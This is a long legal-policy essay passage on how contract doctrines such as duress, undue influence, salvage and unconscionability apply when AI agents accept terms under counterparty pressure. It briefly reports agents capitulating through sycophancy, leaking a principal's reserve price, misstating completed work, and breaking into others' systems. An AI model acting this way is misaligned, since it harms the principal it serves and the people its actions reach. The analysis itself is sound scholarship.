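# Protecting AI agents from irreversible commitments made under pressure

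## How an AI agent binds its principal, and what can go wrong under pressure

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as negotiating, paying or accepting terms, as well as producing text. People and firms now use agents to shop, book travel, deal with suppliers and dispute bills. These actions can commit the user, and the other side of a deal often has good reason to push for a commitment that is hard to reverse. People have long faced this problem when dealing with each other. Courts cancel some agreements that one side obtained by threats or by abusing the other's trust, and some statutes give buyers a few days to change their minds. It is an open question how well those remedies suit software and what should supplement them.

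AI agents have a short commercial history. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats OpenAI's release of Operator in January 2025 as the turning point. Operator ordered groceries and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser, much as a person would. Other companies have since built agents that deal with people beyond the user's screen. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several, including one from Pine AI, Li's own company, that phones businesses to dispute its customers' bills. The four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum expect many more people to have a personal agent of this kind, so in October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

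### Principal, agent and counterparty

The terms "agent" and "principal" come from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that software fits this definition badly because a program does not consent to anything and cannot pay for its mistakes. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) illustrates the second point with a human assistant who has a $100 limit, spends $150 on a courier, and may have to make up the other $50, which nobody could collect from a program.

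"Agent" in "AI agent" is a computing term, while "principal" keeps roughly its legal sense of the person or organisation the agent acts for. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, whether a person, a firm or another AI agent. Li and Shi point out that the principal briefs the agent in one channel, the agent talks to the counterparty in another, and the counterparty never sees the brief. This is awkward because developers have mostly built assistants to help whoever is talking to them, and in a negotiation that may be the counterparty.

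A commitment is any act that binds the principal or cannot be withdrawn without some loss. The plainest example is a payment, such as one Riedl and Desai cite, in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. Its user presumably did not want that. An agent accepts terms when it ticks the box on a checkout page or sends a supplier the word "agreed". It can also make a promise during a conversation. Desai and Riedl recount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline later argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, but the tribunal rejected the argument. An agent with access to a signing tool can also put its principal's electronic signature on a document.

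Disclosure belongs on this list even though telling somebody a fact is not a contract, because nobody can withdraw a fact once the other side has read it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, treats revealing the principal's sensitive facts, strategic weaknesses or limit as a breach of duty.

### Whose deal it is

Software has no legal personality, so it cannot owe money or bring a lawsuit, and the contracts it makes normally bind the person who deployed it. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws for states to adopt, included this rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person cannot disown the action merely because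 the outcome was unexpected. When several firms are involved in one system, UNCITRAL suggests in its guide that courts look at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

National law mostly reaches a similar result. American statutes on electronic contracts hold users to a program's acts when those acts are "legally attributable" to them. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) that this phrase leaves courts some room to decide when a program's act is its user's act. The British competition authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it.

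A principal is often bound by a deal that a human agent made against private instructions. Suppose the owner told the agent never to pay more than 110, and the agent agreed to 140. The instructions define the agent's actual authority, but a third party who reasonably believes that the agent may make the deal can rely on apparent authority. A principal who goes along with the deal afterwards may also ratify it. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, expect apparent authority to matter for software that spends money, because outsiders see the agent's messages but not the user's instructions. They apply the idea chiefly to the company that runs the agent as a service, and it is unsettled how far courts will extend it to the software's own conduct.

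All of this determines only whose deal it is, and UNCITRAL expressly leaves the deal's validity to other rules of law.

### Undoing a deal in law and in fact

A void agreement never had legal effect. If a thief forges a manufacturer's signature on an order, the manufacturer has nothing to cancel. A voidable agreement does have legal effect, but something was wrong with how it was made. It binds until the wronged party cancels it. This cancellation, called rescission, undoes the agreement from the start and puts both sides back where they were before it. In a car sale, for example, the buyer returns the car and the seller refunds the price.

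Agreements made under improper pressure are mostly voidable, so they stand unless the victim notices what happened, decides to cancel and says so within a reasonable time. A firm that pays an extorted price for a year without complaint may lose the right to object. Leaving the choice to the victim is useful because it may prefer to keep the deal if the market has since moved in its favour. But when an agent makes hundreds of purchases a week, the hardest step for its principal is probably noticing that one was made under pressure.

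A commitment is legally irreversible when the principal has no right to cancel it. Many bad deals fall into this category. If an agent pays too much to a seller who used no deception or improper threat, the principal usually has to accept the loss. A commitment is practically irreversible when the principal can't recover the money, secrecy or opportunity it lost, even if a court would rule in its favor. A fraud victim may have a strong legal claim to a payment and still recover nothing, because the payment system treats transfers as final and the fraudster has emptied the account.

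Legal force and practical irreversibility can occur separately. A signed order for goods that the seller has not started to make may be legally binding, but the seller will often cancel it for a small fee. Disclosure can be hard to reverse without being legally binding, as in Li and Shi's example of a used car sale. The owner asks $15,000 and tells her agent in confidence that she would accept $12,000. A buyer asks the agent for her lowest price, and the agent reveals it. No contract exists at that point, so a court has nothing to rescind, but the owner now has little chance of getting $13,500 from that buyer.

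Speed makes agents' commitments harder to reverse in practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, recommend cancellation periods for high-value deals between agents, but concede that people can contest or unwind such a deal "only at human speed". By then other software may have acted on it. For example, a purchasing agent accepts a higher price for parts, a sales agent in the same firm reads the new cost and raises its quotes, and customers either order at the higher price or leave. Rescinding the parts deal does not undo those orders or bring back the lost customers.

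### Five kinds of pressure

Counterparties push in different ways, and it helps to ask what each one changes in the choice before the agent.

A threat makes refusal worse for the other side. It can be proper, such as "we will buy elsewhere", or improper, such as a threat of violence. A threat is credible if its maker would rather carry it out than drop it after a refusal. A bluff can also work, as long as the other side doesn't recognize it as one.

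A deadline reduces the time to think about a deal, compare prices or ask the principal, without changing the deal's terms. An exploding offer is one with a very short deadline set for that purpose. Li and Shi's car buyer makes one, offering $11,500 in cash that day, take it or leave it, and mentioning two other cars to see that afternoon. The agent replies that the price works and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". The two other cars may well exist, but the agent can't tell from a message alone whether a deadline is real.

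Deception corrupts the information an agent relies on. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that misstates its own position to get a deal, for instance by claiming to have finished a job when it has not. They also describe a slower form, in which a counterparty deals honestly for a long time, then cheats when the stakes are highest. An agent that relies on a counterparty's record would be most exposed at that moment.

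A counterparty can exploit an urgent need without lying or making threats, by charging more to somebody in trouble. For example, a tow-truck driver might charge a stranded motorist ten times the usual fee. The driver did not cause the breakdown and may be the only help for miles. This kind of pressure depends on disclosure, because the counterparty has to learn of the need before it can raise the price.

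Unlike other kinds of pressure, repeating a demand adds no information. A person might give in to stop the phone calls, but software gains nothing comparable. Li and Shi nevertheless list repetition, along with ultimatums and false urgency, as a cause of what they call capitulation, in which the agent gives up its principal's stated position without revealing any secret. They attribute capitulation to sycophancy, a tendency to defer to the current speaker that models pick up when developers train them on human ratings.

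A capable counterparty can use more than one of these. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that look for a flaw in the opposing agent and build a strategy around it. Many principals use the same underlying model, so wording that works on one purchasing agent will presumably work on others.

### The parts order

A small manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy components and has a contract with a supplier for parts at 100 each. One morning, the supplier's AI agent writes that the price is now 140 and that deliveries will stop unless the manufacturer accepts within ten minutes.

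The supplier's message openly applies two kinds of pressure, a threat to break an existing contract and a deadline given without a reason. The supplier may also be exploiting an urgent need, depending on the factory's situation. If the factory has three months of stock, the threat is a nuisance. If the production line will stop on Thursday, nobody else makes the part, and the supplier knows this, much of the pressure comes from the factory's need. Deception is also possible and hard to check. The supplier may have no intention of stopping deliveries, or may blame a rise in steel prices that never happened. If the purchasing agent refuses, the supplier can add insistence by repeating the same demand at minutes three, five and eight.

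Even a well-built agent that does its arithmetic correctly may give in to the threat. Suppose 1,000 parts remain on the contract, so giving in costs 40,000, and a stoppage would cost the manufacturer 100,000 before it found parts elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that the supplier carries out the threat. Refusing has an expected cost of 100,000 × *p*, so giving in is cheaper whenever *p* is above 0.4. This calculation omits, among other things, any damages the manufacturer might later win for breach of contract and the likelihood that a supplier who gets 140 today will ask for 160 in the spring.

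The deadline mainly excludes the principal from the decision. In ten minutes, software could query a dozen other suppliers and revise both the 100,000 and the *p*, but that is very little time for the owner, who may be in a meeting.

If the agent accepts, the new price binds the manufacturer, and the commitment is legally irreversible unless the law gives the manufacturer a right to cancel. Even with that right, the manufacturer loses the extra 40 on each part if the agent has already paid the first invoice by a transfer that the bank will not recall and the supplier goes bankrupt before judgment. If the agent pleaded for time by mentioning that the line stops on Thursday, the supplier will remember that at the next negotiation. Refusing is not a safe default either. If the supplier means what it says, the manufacturer loses production time it cannot get back, and perhaps a customer.

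There are five main views on how to protect a principal in the manufacturer's position. Those who rely on contract law after the deal would let the agent agree and have a court cancel the price rise if the supplier obtained it by wrongful pressure. Advocates of limits on authority would prevent the agent from agreeing to 140 without its principal's approval. Supporters of reversible transactions would let the acceptance and payment go through but make sure that somebody could still undo them, for example by having a neutral third party hold the money. Supporters of mandatory delays would have the acceptance take effect only after a fixed time, whatever deadline the supplier had set. Defenders of firm commitments with few exits would hold both sides to what they have agreed, because they think there is less to gain from threatening a party who cannot easily give way, and that few would want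 to deal with a party who can always cancel.

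## Legal doctrines that undo agreements made under pressure

A contract generally binds both sides, even if one of them agreed reluctantly and later regretted it. English and American judges make exceptions for deals that one side got by improper means. Duress covers improper threats, and undue influence covers the abuse of trust or dominance. Maritime law limits what a rescuer can charge a ship in danger. Unconscionability lets a court refuse to enforce very unfair terms that a much stronger party obtained. All four doctrines developed around human victims, and whether software can be coerced is a separate question.

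### Duress

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts treats physical force and threats differently. If a man seizes his neighbor's hand and drags the pen across the page, the contract is void under section 174 because the neighbor never agreed. The official comment, which LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* quotes, calls such a victim "a mere mechanical instrument". Threats, which are far more common, make a contract voidable under section 175 if an improper threat induced the victim to agree and left the victim no reasonable alternative.

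Whether a threat induced an agreement depends on the actual victim, so even an unusually timid person can rely on duress, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains. Whether the victim had a reasonable alternative depends more on what the market offers and how much time the victim has. The same textbook gives the example of a supplier who withholds a shipment until the buyer pays more than the contract price, which is not duress if the buyer could get identical goods from someone else.

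Under Section 176, a threat is improper if it is a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), to seek criminal prosecution, to bring a lawsuit in bad faith, or to break the duty of good faith and fair dealing under a contract with the victim. The last category matters most to businesses because it covers a supplier who uses one signed contract to extract a better one. However, a supplier whose own costs have jumped, and who says honestly that it cannot deliver at the old price, may be acting in good faith. Some other threats are improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair, such as a threat to do something that would hurt the victim without much benefit to the person making the threat.

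The facts of the New York Court of Appeals' *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971) closely resemble the parts order. Loral had a $6 million contract to build radar sets for the US Navy, with a delivery schedule, fixed damages for lateness and a clause that let the Navy cancel if Loral defaulted. Loral bought 23 of about 40 precision gear parts from Austin. In 1966 Loral won a second Navy contract and told Austin it would order only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin's president refused to take an order for fewer than all 40. The next day he said that Austin would stop delivering under the first subcontract unless Loral paid more for those parts, including the ones it had already received, and gave Austin the whole second order. Austin then stopped delivering.

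Loral contacted all ten gear makers on its list of approved vendors. The best offer was to begin deliveries in October, but Loral needed gears for radar sets due in September. On July 22 it wrote to Austin that it had "no choice or alternative" but to accept. A year later, three days after the last delivery, Loral asked Austin to return the increases, about $22,250 in total.

Two lower courts ruled for Austin, and the Court of Appeals reversed them by four votes to three. The majority held that a threat to break a contract is wrongful but is not duress by itself. The victim must also show that it could not get the goods elsewhere in time, and that an ordinary lawsuit for breach would have been an inadequate remedy. Loral met the first requirement with its ten inquiries. It met the second because a right to damages would still have left it without gears in September. Judge Bergan, dissenting,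 thought the lower courts had settled the facts against Loral. A trade registry listed many other suppliers that Loral had never tried, and by Austin's account nobody had made a threat.

The majority used the traditional test, under which a threat must deprive the victim of its free will. The Restatement's wording describes the case better, because Loral was still able to make a reasoned choice but had no acceptable alternative. It surveyed the market, compared the consequences and made what was probably the right decision.

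Under the common law, English courts cancelled contracts only for threats against somebody's person until the 1970s, and the country's highest court did not accept economic duress until 1983. To rescind a contract for economic duress, a claimant now has to prove three things, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021): the other side applied illegitimate pressure, that pressure caused the claimant to agree, and the claimant had no reasonable alternative. The main example of illegitimate pressure in the case law is a threat to break an existing contract unless the other party pays extra.

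### Why lawful threats rarely count

Times Travel was a Birmingham travel agency that sold almost nothing except tickets for Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline flying directly between the UK and Pakistan. In 2012 it was one of several agencies that thought the airline owed them commission. That September the airline gave notice that it would end the agency's contract and reduced its fortnightly allocation of tickets from 300 to 60. The contract allowed both steps. The airline then offered a new contract if the agency gave up its claims for past commission, and refused to let one of the agency's directors take a draft away to read and discuss with a lawyer. The agency signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business.

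The trial judge later found that the airline had owed the agency much of the money in its claim, which was for more than £1.2 million before credits and interest. All five Supreme Court judges still let the waiver stand.

The judges' main reason was that lawful threats are part of ordinary bargaining. A seller who says "140 or no deal" is threatening not to sell. If that could be duress, judges would have to decide which hard bargains are socially acceptable. English contract law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against using superior bargaining power, and the judges regard monopolies as a matter for Parliament. They also worried that firms could not rely on a settlement if the other side might later reopen it by claiming to have been pressured.

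An appeal court in New South Wales has gone further and confined duress to unlawful conduct. This rule is easy to apply, but the British judges rejected it, partly because of blackmail. A blackmailer often threatens to reveal something true, which he has a right to reveal. It would be odd for the civil law to uphold a contract produced by a threat that the criminal law punishes.

Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five judges, found only two situations in which English courts had cancelled a deal because of a lawful threat. In one, somebody uses knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative to get a personal benefit. In an 1866 case, a bank hinted that it might prosecute a man for forging his father's signature, and the father mortgaged his property to cover the debt. In the other, a party already exposed to a legal claim uses reprehensible means to make the claimant vulnerable,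 so that the claimant gives up the claim. A shipowner did this to a customer with a cargo of scrap metal bound for China. The owner broke its contract by hiring the ship to somebody else, then promised a substitute ship and full compensation, so the customer did not look for another vessel. Once time was short, the owner offered the substitute only if the customer waived all its claims.

Lord Burrows agreed with the result in Times Travel but would have used a different test. He would cancel a waiver if the threatening party had deliberately made the victim more vulnerable and did not genuinely believe that it had a defense to the claim. Under that test, the waiver stood because the airline honestly, though wrongly, believed that it owed no commission. Loke and Sin (2022), in *Constructing Lawful Act Duress*, trace the disagreement to whether judges should infer illegitimate pressure from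 all the circumstances or focus on what makes the demand unjustified.

Lord Burrows's test is easier to state, but a victim would often struggle to meet it, because they would have to prove what the other side really believed. Lord Hodge pointed out that firms press claims without a clear idea of their legal rights, hoping for a settlement, and that their lawyers may reasonably disagree about who is right. Lord Burrows replied that courts deal with such questions all the time, and that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence a judge will want before accepting that someone held it. Under Lord Hodge's narrower test, an agreement stands even if it was won by a dishonest demand, provided the party making the demand used only its bargaining power. He expected American and Canadian courts to be more receptive to challenges to such agreements, because contract law in both countries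 includes a general duty of good faith.

### Losing the right to cancel

A victim of duress can lose the right to cancel a deal by approving it, in words or by conduct, after the pressure has stopped. Lawyers call this affirmation. The standard example is North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai, an English case from 1979. A shipbuilder demanded more than the agreed price, and the buyer paid because it needed the ship. The judge found economic duress, but the buyer lost because it had taken delivery and then waited months to complain. In an Ontario case from 1988, a manager confronted an employee of an investment firm without warning and had him sign for a client's debt on the spot. The employee would also have won if he had not approved the contract through his later conduct.

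New York courts also require a victim to claim its money back promptly. Austin argued that Loral had waited too long because it raised the matter only in July 1967. The New York Court of Appeals excused the delay because Austin could have stopped deliveries again at any time until the last gear arrived. A victim can therefore stay quiet while the other side can still threaten it, but should complain soon after the threat ends. A victim can also lose the right to undo the agreement for reasons outside its control, for instance if an innocent third party has bought the goods or if the two sides can no longer be returned to their original positions.

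### Undue influence

Someone who trusts another person enough may sign whatever that person asks them to, even without a threat. The leading English decision on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which covered eight appeals. In seven of them, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts. When the bank tried to take the home, she argued that she had signed under her husband's undue influence and that the bank should have realized this.

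The person who alleges undue influence has to prove it, but Lord Nicholls explained that she can move the burden of producing evidence to the other party by showing that she trusted him with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. A child's gift of nearly everything she owns to a parent calls for an explanation, but a birthday present does not. If the other party then offers no satisfactory evidence that the claimant decided freely, the court can infer that he abused his influence. In some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient but not husband and wife, the court presumes the influence itself and will not hear argument against it. A claimant need not show that the deal was bad for her, although people rarely challenge deals that did them no harm.

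The remedy is again cancellation, but a person who waits too long to ask for it can lose the right to it. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), a woman gave almost all her property to the head of her religious order. She asked for it back several years after leaving, and the court held that she had waited too long.

The wives' cases were harder than Allcard because the bank had not pressured anyone. The House of Lords ruled that a bank is on notice of the risk of undue influence whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts. The bank must then write to the wife directly, ask her to choose a solicitor and, with the husband's consent, send that solicitor the details of his borrowing. It should not go ahead until the solicitor confirms in writing that he has advised her. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, tell her that the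 decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to proceed. If a bank skips these steps and the wife proves undue influence, she can cancel the security.

Independent advice can protect the transaction because someone outside the relationship has explained to the wife, without her husband present, what signing would mean. It also gives the bank something it can check. A bank cannot investigate a marriage, and Lord Nicholls thought that most wives would be outraged if it tried. But he accepted that a person can fully understand a deal and still be acting under someone else's influence. The solicitor normally cannot veto the transaction, since an adult is entitled to make an unwise decision.

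Counsel for the wives called the existing practice a charade, in which solicitors gave perfunctory advice and the banks knew it. The judges responded by setting out what the advice must cover at a minimum. They still let a bank rely on the solicitor's letter unless the bank knows, or ought to realize, that the advice was inadequate. If the advice was poor, the wife's remedy is to sue the solicitor. Advice therefore protects the bank's contract more reliably than it protects the wife. Lord Nicholls defended this as a compromise. Many small businesses raise their first capital on the owner's home, and banks would stop lending on jointly owned homes if they could not count on both signatures.

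The rule applies beyond marriage. In a 1997 case, a junior employee who owned no shares in the company she worked for had given a bank an unlimited guarantee of its overdraft and a charge over her flat. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have been on its guard.

*Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) concerned a loan that was only partly for one partner's benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had borrowed £384,000, of which £39,500, about a tenth, was to pay off his car loan and credit card. The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing, but the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must follow the procedure whenever more than a trivial part of such a loan visibly goes toward one partner's debts. Lenders are in no position to estimate how much influence one partner has over another, and the steps are simple enough to take every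 time.

### Rescue at sea

A tow-truck driver who overcharges a stranded motorist has made no improper threat and has no relationship of trust to abuse. Courts have long dealt with the same problem at sea, where they have been unusually willing to change the agreed price.

*Post v. Jones*, a US Supreme Court case from the 1850s, concerned the wreck of a whaling ship, the Richmond, near the Bering Strait. Justice Grier wrote that in August, winter was at most fifteen or twenty days away, the nearest safe port was 5,000 miles off in Hawaii, and the crew could leave only aboard other whalers known to be cruising nearby. The captains of those whalers bought the Richmond and her cargo at an auction where nobody else could bid, rather than just rescuing the crew and claiming a reward.

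A captain may sell a ship and its cargo in a case of absolute necessity, but the US Supreme Court held that this power did not extend to a sale that was "the price of safety", so the sales were invalid. The whalers had still saved valuable property, so the court gave them half of its net value, plus freight for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York. The court went further than rescission by replacing the bargain with a reasonable reward.

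In a similar English decision, The Port Caledonia and The Anna (1903), a tug captain made an extortionate offer to a ship in an emergency, and the ship's captain accepted because he had little choice. The court drastically reduced the tug's claim, as the UK Supreme Court later recounted.

Article 7 of the 1989 *International Convention on Salvage* made this approach a treaty rule. It allows a contract or any of its terms to be annulled or modified if a party agreed under undue influence or the influence of danger and the terms are inequitable. The same applies if the payment is far too large or far too small for the services the rescuer actually gave. Ireland's version, in the *Merchant Shipping (Salvage and Wreck) Act, 1993*, gives this power to a judge or an arbitrator.

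A shipowner who relies on danger has to show the danger and the unfair terms, but does not have to show that there was a threat or that the rescuer caused the emergency. The ground based on payment does not require pressure, and it can also help a rescuer who asked for too little. Article 7 itself sets no deadline for objecting and does not mention affirmation.

Salvage has features that make this power workable. Rescuers traditionally earned nothing for a failed attempt, a principle the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, describes as "no cure, no pay". If courts merely cancelled high prices, fewer ships would turn aside to help. Judges can set a new price instead because they can base it on factors such as the value of the property saved and the work involved. Ordinary contracts often provide no such basis, and the stranded motorist cannot invoke Article 7. Lord Hodge cautioned in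 Times Travel that the rules of salvage may depend on special features of maritime law.

### Unconscionability

American discussions usually start with Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company, a 1965 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods from the store on installments over several years. The store's printed form spread each payment across all her purchases, so she owed something on every item until she had paid for all of them. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to repossess everything.

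The appeals court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice for one party combined with terms that unreasonably favor the other. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Williams's contracts met this test. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that governs sales of goods in nearly every state, also lets judges act against unconscionable terms. They can refuse to enforce the whole contract, remove one clause or limit a clause's effect, and they judge the terms as of the time the parties agreed.

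Canada's Supreme Court applied its own version of unconscionability to an online contract in Uber v Heller (2020). David Heller delivered food in Ontario through Uber's app and wanted to bring a class action over drivers' employment rights. The standard terms he had accepted required any dispute to go to arbitration in the Netherlands, which would have cost him about US$14,500 to begin, most of what he earned in a year. The majority required unequal bargaining power and a resulting improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly favored the stronger party or disadvantaged the weaker one. It held that Heller did not have to show Uber knew of his weakness. It found the arbitration clause invalid, so his case could continue in an Ontario court.

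English courts can set aside a whole transaction as an unconscionable bargain. According to the UK Supreme Court, the weaker party must have been at a serious disadvantage through something like poverty, ignorance or lack of advice, the stronger party must have exploited this in a morally culpable way, and the result must be oppressive as well as hard. The claimant normally has to prove all this, but an old line of cases makes the buyer show that the deal was fair if the seller was poor, ignorant and without independent advice. Nearly all successful claimants have been individuals. An appeal court has accepted that a company's very weak bargaining position might count as a serious disadvantage, but Times Travel's lawyers did not base their case on this.

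English claimants can lose the right by affirming the agreement or delaying, much as they can with undue influence. In the United States, unconscionability is mainly a defense against someone trying to enforce a contract, so a party that has already paid is in a weaker position than one that has only promised to pay. This is a drawback when an agent pays within seconds of agreeing.

### The parts order under each doctrine

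| Doctrine | What a court examines | Who has to prove it | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duress | The threat and the victim's alternatives | The victim | Cancel the agreement |
| Undue influence | The relationship | The victim, though trust plus an unexplained deal shifts the burden of producing evidence | Cancel the agreement |
| Salvage | The danger and the price | The party attacking the contract | Cancel the agreement or change the price |
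| Unconscionability | The terms and the parties' inequality | Usually the weaker party | Cancel the agreement, or refuse to enforce all or part of it |

Suppose the manufacturer's agent accepted the supplier's price of 140, and the owner comes out of a meeting and wants to cancel.

Undue influence probably won't help the manufacturer, because the two firms deal at arm's length and the manufacturer never relied on the supplier to look after its interests. The answer might change if the supplier's software had managed the factory's stock for years and had advised keeping only a few days' supply. The manufacturer would then have placed something like trust in the supplier to manage its affairs, and the higher price would call for an explanation.

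Salvage law does not cover the manufacturer's urgent need, because it applies only to rescuing ships and other property in danger at sea. Unconscionability is also a weak argument. Judges are reluctant to protect one business from another, even when the price rises by 40 percent, and an English court would also require proof that the supplier culpably exploited a serious disadvantage. Under Canadian law, the manufacturer would not have to prove what the supplier knew, but it would still have to show that 140 was an improvident price, which is difficult if other buyers pay a similar amount.

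Duress is the manufacturer's best argument, since the supplier threatened to break an existing contract. If the production line will stop on Thursday and nobody else makes the part, the case looks a lot like Austin. If the manufacturer has three months of stock, the argument is much weaker, because it could have refused and looked for another supplier. It is less clear whether an ordinary lawsuit would be adequate. A court can award money for lost production, so the manufacturer would do well to stress harm that is harder to price, such as the loss of a customer.

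Much would depend on what the agent did in those ten minutes. If it asked a dozen suppliers and none could deliver by Thursday, its records would help show that it had no alternative, as Loral's ten inquiries did. If it accepted in the second minute without asking anyone, the supplier could object that it had not tried other companies, as Judge Bergan did about Loral. A consumer who cancels under a cooling-off statute needs none of this evidence, because the statute allows withdrawal without giving a reason.

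If the manufacturer wins, it can recover what it paid above the contract price. It can reasonably keep quiet while it depends on the supplier for deliveries. Once it has the parts or a second source, it should object quickly, because paying 140 for another six months without complaint would look like affirmation.

If the manufacturer instead had no contract for future parts and placed a new order each month at the going price, the supplier could lawfully refuse to sell at 100. After Times Travel, an English court would almost certainly hold the manufacturer to the price of 140, even if the supplier was the only source and knew that the line would stop on Thursday.

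## The case for relying on contract law after the deal

The simplest way to protect the manufacturer is to let its agent accept the price of 140 and rely on a court for any remedy. On this view an AI agent is a tool, like a fax machine. Its agreements bind its principal, but the principal keeps every defense it would have had if it had typed the acceptance itself. If the supplier's threat amounted to duress, a court can order the supplier to return the increase, as the New York Court of Appeals did for Loral.

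Relying on contract law after the deal adds work only when a deal goes wrong. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases a year, and counterparties obtain five of them by improper pressure. An approval step or a waiting period would slow down all 10,000 unless somebody could pick out the five in advance. A judge reviews only the five, and has the messages and enough time to check a seller's claims, such as whether the price of steel really rose. Being bound by its agent's deals also gives a firm a good reason to choose a careful agent.

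Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson thought it was not the time for new laws, though he might consider new powers if product liability and consumer protection law prove inadequate. Ferguson also objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. In *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, Bolt (2026) reports that he compared them to a hammer and said that the man who wields it should answer for the result. Ferguson was mostly talking about companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems. In the remarks that either writer quotes, he did not discuss how to protect a company when somebody exploits its agent, which is a different problem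 from holding the company responsible for what the agent does to others.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed legislation, described in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make them operate like fiduciaries, who must by law put a client's interests first. The proposal was still a discussion draft when Forkast reported on it, and the Congressional Research Service had found in July 2026 that no federal guidance dealt specifically with such agents. A fiduciary duty would govern how an agent treats its user, but it would not by itself let the user cancel a deal with a supplier. The user would still have to rely on contract law for that.

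### Contracts that no human reviewed

American law has long accepted that two programs can make a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from a person's decision to program and use the machine. In their example, a carmaker's computer sends an order, and a supplier's computer confirms it and processes the shipment, with no human involved.

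Section 9 deals with whom an act is attributed to. The official comments attribute a purchase order to the person or firm behind it, whether a person types it, an employee with authority types it, or a computer programmed to reorder stock issues it. The drafters reasoned that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". But they foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent with those abilities in mind.

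The Act removes only the objection that no human was involved. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws stressed that the Act was not a general contract statute and that ordinary contract rules still applied. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the price of 140 by proving that nobody at the factory saw the supplier's message, but it can still argue duress.

### Errors that section 10 covers

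The Act also has a rule for accidental errors. Suppose a shopper means to order one lamp, types 11, and the store's website processes the order without a confirmation screen. Under section 10(2), the shopper can avoid the order by telling the store promptly, taking reasonable steps to return the lamps, and not using or benefiting from them. The drafters thought people needed this rule because a program may ship the goods before anyone can correct the mistake. The parties cannot agree to exclude the rule, so a store has a strong incentive to add a confirmation screen.

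Section 10(1) covers parties who have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If the buyer follows the procedure, the seller skips it, and the procedure would have revealed the error, the buyer can avoid the faulty order. This could help two firms whose agents trade with each other, but only if they set up the procedure beforehand.

Most of the trouble an AI agent can cause its principal falls outside section 10(2). The rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program. It doesn't apply when two agents deal with each other, because no individual makes an error at that point. If the buyer's own agent misreads an instruction, the official comments call this a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. A buyer also loses the protection if the website offered a chance to correct the order, presumably even if the buyer's agent clicked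 through the confirmation screen in a fraction of a second. The rule doesn't cover pressure at all, because an agent that accepts 140 under threat has read the price correctly.

Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) more generously. They describe a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and advise the company behind it that customers can reverse such purchases if they had no way to prevent or correct the error. That reading fits the text if the customer typed 100 by mistake while instructing the company's agent, but not if the customer asked for one mug and the agent ordered 100. Their practical advice is still sensible, because a company that shows customers the order before it becomes final will catch many errors, and a customer who sees the order and lets it go through has arguably approved it.

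The general law of mistake is harder to use. Under the Restatement, a party can cancel because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal, made a material difference, and was not a risk that party had to bear. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake unless the agent had left a note mentioning the conference in Texas. It is also unclear whether customers accept the risk of such errors just by using an agent, since everybody knows agents make them.

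### Quoine v B2C2

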